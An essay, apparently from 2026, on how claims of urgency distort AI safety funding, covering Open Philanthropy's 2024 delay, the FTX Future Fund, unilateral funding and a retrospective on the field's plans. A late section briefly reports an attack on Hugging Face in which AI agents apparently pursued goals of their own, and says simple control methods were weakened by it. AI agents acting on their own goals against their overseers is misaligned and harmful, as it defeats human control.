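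A second payment also needs a second decision, and if that takes another 11 weeks, the team will either stop work or miss the date. The funder should write down in January what the team has to show by the end of March, and promise to pay within a week if the team succeeds. This takes less staff time than a fresh review, and the team can plan around it.

Congress could still override the Illinois law after the second payment, and a March deadline can't remove that risk because a federal bill might take all year. The funder could pay the $350,000 in monthly instalments that stop if the requirement disappears. Or it could decide that methods for auditing AI companies would be worth having even without the requirement, in which case it should fund the project for that reason and give less weight to the January date.

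## What goes wrong when funding rests on urgency

A funder can rush to meet a deadline that doesn't exist, or move too slowly and miss a real opportunity, and guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely.

Suppose rushing a grant costs $50,000, because quick checks let through more weak projects, but saves $250,000 if the window of opportunity is closing. Rushing is then worthwhile if the chance that the window is closing is above 20%. If rushing costs $150,000, perhaps because the project could do harm, the chance has to be above 60%. So a funder can reasonably rush a small research grant because of a doubtful deadline, but refuse to rush a grant for a national campaign on equally doubtful evidence.

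Both mistakes are hard to spot afterwards. A project funded in a needless rush may still go well, and an opportunity that nobody funded usually leaves no record.

### Open Philanthropy's slow year

Alexander Berger, who runs the organisation now called Coefficient Giving, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (March 2025) that it had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024 and that this was too slow. The $168 million total for that year also covers security and fieldbuilding. Berger attributes the slowness mainly to trouble hiring senior staff and to disappointing results from earlier technical grants.

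The disappointment may well have been justified at the time. But AI models then became capable enough for researchers to test predictions about dangerous behaviour on them, which made the research more valuable. Berger thinks his organisation was too slow to revise its view after this change. It was probably also slow on information security, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. It had recognised early that this mattered, but for several years nobody on its staff was clearly responsible for it.

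Some people had called for faster spending much earlier. In a 2023 online discussion, an evaluator at another fund guessed that the effective altruism community was spending $100–200 million a year. He thought $1 billion a year would be reasonable if the community had $10 billion and AI was ten years away. The head of the organisation that ran his fund disagreed, saying that many of the projects funders were rejecting were harmful or had little upside. Berger's admission supports the evaluator's view, at least for technical research.

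Berger doesn't estimate how much harm the delay did. The organisation could still pay for technical research in 2025, and did, so no window of opportunity closed. But it lost time, and new researchers lost the experience they would have gained by starting a year or two earlier. Processing applications faster wouldn't have prevented this, because the organisation was relying on an old judgement about a whole field. To catch this kind of mistake, a funder has to check regularly whether its reasons for rating an area low still hold.

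### The FTX Future Fund

The usual worry about fast grants is that funders check them less carefully, and people often cite Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund as a warning. The fund started in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion, according to *Future Fund*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. By mid-2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including about $20 million for work on AI.

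*The Future Fund's Regranting Program* offered part-time grantmakers budgets, typically of $250,000 to a few million dollars each, to spend within about six months. More than 100 people eventually had one. The fund's staff usually reviewed their choices within 72 hours, looking mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest.

In the spring of 2022, *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* responded to critics who thought the fund was approving almost anything. It describes several checks on a typical grant: one staff member looked for warning signs, another endorsed the grant, and someone else gave final approval. Two people read each of the more than 1,700 applications to the fund's open call, and at least two outside experts then read most of those the fund went on to support. Some slower funders promise less checking than this.

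When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned and said in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised (Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). Some researchers at leading universities never received their money, while others were trying to repay grants before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply to it for funding (Stern, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*).

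Some large grantees gave money back. The charity Effective Ventures agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation (Protos, *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*). The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, also returned all its FTX funds (*BERI returns all FTX funds*).

These were serious harms, but hasty grantmaking didn't cause the collapse. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and the Future Fund would have run out of money in the same week even if it had spent six months on every application. Its speed mattered mainly because it meant more people depended on the fund when the money ran out. The fund also gave a reason other than urgency for moving quickly, saying it wanted to test new ways of giving away money on a large scale. The case is therefore weak evidence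 about urgent AI grants.

It is better evidence that grantees should check the donor. One reader of the fund's reply asked in a comment whether having FTX in the fund's name would hurt effective altruism if the company had a scandal, and nobody answered.

### What applicants learn to say

If funders read applications with deadlines sooner and don't check the deadlines, applicants have a reason to invent them. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants have real deadlines and the other 80 falsely claim to. All 100 are then in the fast queue, and the 20 with real deadlines wait as long as they would if there were no fast queue.

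There is some evidence that easy money attracts dishonest applicants. *The Vultures Are Circling*, an April 2022 post by a writer calling himself CitizenTen, described people online who boasted of getting grants by pretending to care about a cause. As people began to expect donations from AI company staff, *The funding conversation we left unfinished* quoted the passage in December 2025, and *Maybe this will sound impolite* quoted it in May 2026. All three contain the same anecdote, and readers of the original asked which online circles it came from. One of them still expected such large sums to attract people like this.

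The boasts were also about feigned interest, not false deadlines. Exaggerated urgency is probably common, because it is easy to claim and hard to disprove, but few cases are documented. A funder's best protection is to ask for evidence that would exist only if the deadline were real, such as the job offer in the auditing example.

### Slow work and missed forecasts

A funder that judges projects by whether they will be ready before an early deadline will turn down training and basic research every year. If the deadline keeps moving back, the field will not have done work it had time to do.

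*Have we already lost?* (2026), a three-part retrospective published on LessWrong in April, describes a plan that relied on this kind of reasoning. In 2024 many people in AI safety hoped to buy time, build AI systems that could safely do research, and use those systems to solve the remaining problems. They assumed that humans had neither the time nor the ability to solve the technical problems of alignment themselves. The retrospective's writer thinks they put the least effort into working out how to turn AI's help into solutions. One commenter said this had been the plan of one circle of organisations, not of the whole field.

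But the field also paid for slow research, and the results so far are modest. The writer lists several ambitious attempts to solve large parts of the alignment problem, including efforts to understand the inner workings of models thoroughly, and says none has "really paid off in a massive way". Training has not been neglected either. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, trains more than 100 people a year, and Coefficient Giving reports that BlueDot Impact's courses have trained over 4,500. Funding based on urgency is more likely to hurt research projects that need five years to show anything, but this is hard to confirm because, as Ord complains, nobody can easily see how the field divides its work.

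Ord and Cotton-Barratt worried that people who predict too early a date lose credibility. The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts back and forth, yet lawmakers and journalists still consult forecasters like these. *The AI people have been right a lot*, a 2026 post by a former sceptic, suggests one reason. The writer had dismissed AI as "a nothingburger" and now accepts that the people worried about it were right about where it was heading. Being right about the direction apparently helps forecasters stay credible even when their dates change. The post also notes that the worried people may have predicted correctly without their work having changed anything.

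Warning of a specific deadline risks more credibility than making a general forecast. A senator who hears that a bill must pass by spring, and later that it must pass by autumn, has good reason to doubt both claims.

### When one funder goes ahead alone

If several funders can each pay for a project without the others' consent, the project goes ahead when the most optimistic funder likes it. Harmful projects therefore get money more often than they would if the funders went by their average judgement, a problem known as the *unilateralist's curse*.

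Suppose a project would do harm, and each of five funders has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it good. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 41%. If hurry raises each funder's error rate to 20%, the chance is 67%. Hurry also leaves each funder less time to ask the others why they declined.

A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy raised this problem in the 2023 discussion. She said that a substantial fraction, though far from all, of the applications funders rejected in her area seemed harmful and not just poor value. Others replied that people had used this argument to let only a few people make decisions, and that those few had made serious mistakes of their own. Both points seem fair. A single central funder would avoid the curse, but if it wrongly rejected a good project, no one else could fund it.

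Funders can't easily warn each other about harmful projects. As one reader pointed out, grantmakers usually stop investigating once they are sure a project isn't good enough, well before they can be sure it is harmful. Warning other funders takes more work and may make an enemy of the applicant. The reader suggested asking three randomly chosen evaluators and blocking a project only if all three thought it harmful. If 30% of evaluators thought a project harmful, the panel would block it about 3% of the time. At 70%, the figure would be about 34%, and at 90%, about 73%. The panel would rarely block a good project, but it would let through many that most evaluators thought harmful.

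Clear cases of one AI safety funder doing damage in this way are hard to find. Berger suspects advocates may have overstepped in 2024, and says the original version of California's SB 1047 turned some thoughtful and influential people against AI safety regulation. This fits the pattern, since one group's bill can make every other group's work harder. But he thinks some opposition was inevitable as AI became more valuable.

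*The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes a case on the other side, in which people warned the campaign group ControlAI about the risks of talking openly to politicians about extinction. ControlAI went ahead, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and won 112 supporters for its campaign for binding regulation. ControlAI is reporting its own success, and signing up to a campaign is much easier than passing a law. Still, the backlash people warned about doesn't seem to have happened in Britain.

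### Do short timelines mean a lower bar?

In the 2023 discussion, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, two commenters disagreed about how short timelines should affect a funder's standards. One, who wanted the field to switch to campaigning for a slowdown or a pause, argued that short timelines called for a lower funding bar and somewhat less worry about downside risks, especially if there were only months left to get a moratorium.

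The other commenter thought the right amount of caution depended on what a grantee might do. Work on safety standards or controls on computing power could be very valuable if it was specific, achievable and verifiable, but vague campaigns could create opposition that damaged "later, better efforts". The first commenter asked how much later those efforts would be and complained that the community's leaders were "asleep at the wheel".

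Lowering the funding bar and worrying less about harm need separate arguments. Short timelines support a lower bar, because unspent money may never be useful. They justify ignoring possible harm only if so little time is left that the harm would hardly matter. A clumsy campaign that alienates lawmakers for three years does almost no harm if everything will be settled within three months, but it does a lot of harm if advocates still need those lawmakers later, as they did in 2026.

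The cautious side was also too confident. The second commenter thought existing projects on standards and computing power were on track to be quite good. But the plan the cautious side had protected then largely failed for other reasons. By 2026 the main voluntary standards had weakened, and the United States still had no federal limit on training.

A funder could accept part of each view by lowering the bar for grants whose worst outcome is wasted money, such as a researcher's salary, and leaving it unchanged for public campaigns and draft laws. Under that policy, Open Philanthropy would have funded much of what it missed in 2024, since the worst outcome of most technical research grants is wasted money.

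### Strain on the people doing the work

Staff can work at an emergency pace for a few weeks, but if their funder announces a new closing window every year, they never get to slow down, and experienced people may leave. This is plausible, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

The nearest documented example comes from 2022, when someone who worked with project leaders told the Future Fund that its sudden wealth was causing widespread distress among them. The distress came more from confusion than from overwork, because the leaders couldn't tell how funders judged merit and the fund gave most rejected applicants no feedback. The fund's staff replied that writing feedback for everyone would have slowed their other work considerably.

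Another commenter, who regularly gave feedback to more than 80 people, thought choosing a reason from a short list would take little time. A defender of the fund agreed that this would probably be fine. So at least some of the strain could have been avoided without slowing decisions.

### Urgency as a reason to race

People who believe that dangerous AI is coming soon whatever they do may conclude that a careful developer should build it first, and then fund, work for or invest in one. Each new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry, so acting on the belief that dangerous AI is coming soon can help make it true.

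People argue most about Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI. In the discussion *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, one defender said the money was a small price for a seat on OpenAI's board, and that this influence had increased the company's attention to alignment. The same person thought the main downside was that the grant implied an endorsement of OpenAI, which encouraged people from the effective altruism community to work there. A commenter on *What just happened?*, a retrospective by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, cited writers who think the grant left the world worse off.

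The OpenAI grant is an imperfect example because its funder, Open Philanthropy, wasn't expecting transformative AI within a few years. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. The field's later reliance on Anthropic is a better example. The 2024 plan treated a halt as infeasible for the time being and included heavy investment in Anthropic, partly to gain a "seat at the table". *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, published in August 2026, lists trusting Anthropic too much among the field's current mistakes and compares it with the earlier trust in OpenAI.

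Supporters can reply that Anthropic would have existed anyway. One of its early backers, who also funds safety work, thought the founders could have raised just as much elsewhere, possibly at a better valuation. Anthropic has also taken steps that a less careful leading developer might not have, such as letting METR's staff work inside the company. But METR found that the company's progress has also sped up. It is still unclear whether Anthropic has left the world with more time or less, and a funder shouldn't count support for a leading developer as safety work simply because time is short.

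### Which deadlines came true?

The table lists several claims and plans from 2022 to 2025 that were specific enough to check. People tend to remember the striking ones, so the table can't show how often such claims are right.

| Claim, plan or threat | Implied date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: AI may pose real cyber and biological risks in two to three years | Late 2025 to late 2026 | Right about cyber; biology less clear |
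| Commenter, 2023: perhaps only months to get a moratorium | 2023 | No moratorium; people are still campaigning |
| Discussion post, 2023: chances to spend on the US elections | November 2024 | Closed on schedule |
| Anthropic, 2024: governments should act within 18 months | End of April 2026 | Partly met; demands have since grown |
| Congress, 2025: proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws | On passage | Did not pass; states kept legislating |
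| EU AI Act: main high-risk duties | August 2026 | Moved to December 2027 |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025: a "narrow window" for donors | None | Impossible to score |

The fixed election date was the most reliable of these, and it mattered because the administration that took office in January 2025 opposed much of what AI safety groups wanted.

The proposed ban on state laws was a real threat that didn't materialise. Congress refused to pass it, and President Trump then tried to achieve the same thing by executive order in December 2025, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. By mid-2026 Congress was negotiating over a new version, which would trade limits on state laws for rules on online safety (TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). A group that rushed to pass a state law in 2025 might have been right to, even though the window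 stayed open, because nobody could have known it would.

Political openings can also close and reopen. The Senate held a much-discussed series of forums on AI in 2023, but no meaningful legislation followed in 2024, and Berger noticed that interest in AI safety policy had fallen. Interest returned after the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who had given up on Congress in 2024 would have missed the second opening.

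Anthropic made its 18-month claim in *The case for targeted regulation*, published on 31 October 2024, which said that the window for proactive risk prevention was "closing fast". Anthropic wanted companies to publish their safety policies and risk evaluations, with some way to verify them, and wanted rules that rewarded better safety and security practices.

California and New York had passed transparency laws by the end of April 2026, but there was no federal law. Around mid-2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were now "clearly here" and that governments' early actions were at least a year behind AI. He called for mandatory outside testing and for giving government the power to block dangerous models.

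By his account, then, the chance to act before serious cyber risks appeared had gone. But he also says the measures he now wants would have been difficult to design in 2024, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. A transparency law was possible and useful within the 18 months, but a good testing law may not have been. A government that missed the April deadline therefore hadn't necessarily lost the chance to pass a good testing law. Anthropic's claim would have been easier to judge if it had given each kind of law its own date.

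### A verdict on the 2024 plan

*Have we already lost?* concludes that the AI safety community has not passed the point of no return. Its writer, who helped draft an early proposal for companies' conditional safety policies, is frank about what went wrong.

The second part of *Have we already lost?* begins with the policies under which companies were supposed to stop development when tests revealed dangerous capabilities they couldn't handle. Many of these turned out to be vaguer than Anthropic's, and Anthropic then loosened its own. AI also progressed so fast that the writer can no longer rule out nearly complete automation of coding by 2028. American politics became much less favourable. The writer also believes that most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, now works for Anthropic, though one commenter called this an exaggeration.

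The third part of *Have we already lost?* explains why the writer still has hope. Most government AI safety institutes survived, and some grew. The American public remains very sceptical of AI. Concrete examples of danger are easier to take seriously than abstract arguments. Quarrels with the United States have made European governments more willing to act independently. Simple methods of controlling models have also worked longer than some people expected.

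The attack on Hugging Face has since weakened that last reason. About three months before it, the writer had seen no AI system pursue goals of its own in a sustained way and no deliberate sabotage of a company's work. The attack doesn't overturn the conclusion, because the agents' readable reasoning did help investigators afterwards, but it somewhat weakens the case for optimism.

A commenter also objected to defining defeat as losing control of the outcome, since other people might still steer events well. Kokotajlo's point of no return drew a similar objection. The retrospective is most useful to funders as a list of which approaches have become less promising. Voluntary commitments look like a worse investment than they did in 2024, and government institutes a better one.

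### Remedies, and which ones funders have tried

| Remedy | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|
| Written expiry dates for timing claims | Apparently not as a rule for applicants; the Future Fund set an end date for its regranting trial |
| Scoring claims later | For grant outcomes and AI forecasts, but apparently not for funding deadlines |
| Reserved budgets for slow work | In part, through separate programmes for training and capacity |
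| Reversible commitments | Yes, through staged grants and companies' conditional policies |

An expiry date would require an applicant to say when the claim of urgency stops being true. The auditing team might write that its reason for urgency no longer holds if no audit firm has chosen its methods by the end of 2027. If the team comes back in 2028 with the same argument, the funder can ask what changed. The Future Fund, which collapsed in November 2022, had sensibly used the same idea by planning to review its regranting that October, six months after the full launch.

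Funders could also score these claims. Suppose someone gives each of ten windows an 80% chance of closing by its date, and five do. A common measure, the *Brier score*, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the window closed by its date and 0 if it didn't. This person's score is (5 × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.34. Lower is better, so they would have done better by saying 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25.

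According to Berger, Open Philanthropy's staff already made and tracked predictions about the main outcomes of their grants. They could add a prediction about the deadline in a few minutes. It is easy to check, for example, whether an audit firm chose its methods by October. It is harder to tell whether a later grant would have achieved the same result, because nobody can observe what would have happened.

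Scoring only the grants a funder made would also miss the opportunities it passed up. In 2022 a reader suggested that the Future Fund assess both its accepted and its rejected applications after a few years. This remedy is the most likely to reveal an error like Open Philanthropy's. A funder could start at low cost by following up each year on 20 rejected applications that had cited a deadline, to find out whether the window closed and whether someone else funded the work.

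Reserving part of the budget for slow work protects it from each year's emergency. Coefficient Giving has long had a separate team for building capacity, which protects training in a similar way, though its short-timelines team reserves staff time for urgent projects. A fixed share can become wasteful if advanced AI is a year away, so the funder should set the share once a year and leave it alone in between.

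Reversible funding commitments limit the damage when a deadline proves false, but they give a grantee's staff little security, as the auditing example showed. Promising six months' notice before funding ends would cost up to $300,000 for a team that spends $50,000 a month, and would help the team recruit people who have other offers. Companies' safety policies proved too easy to reverse. A funder who pays for work on voluntary commitments should assume that a company may withdraw them when they become expensive, and ask what the work would be worth if that happened.
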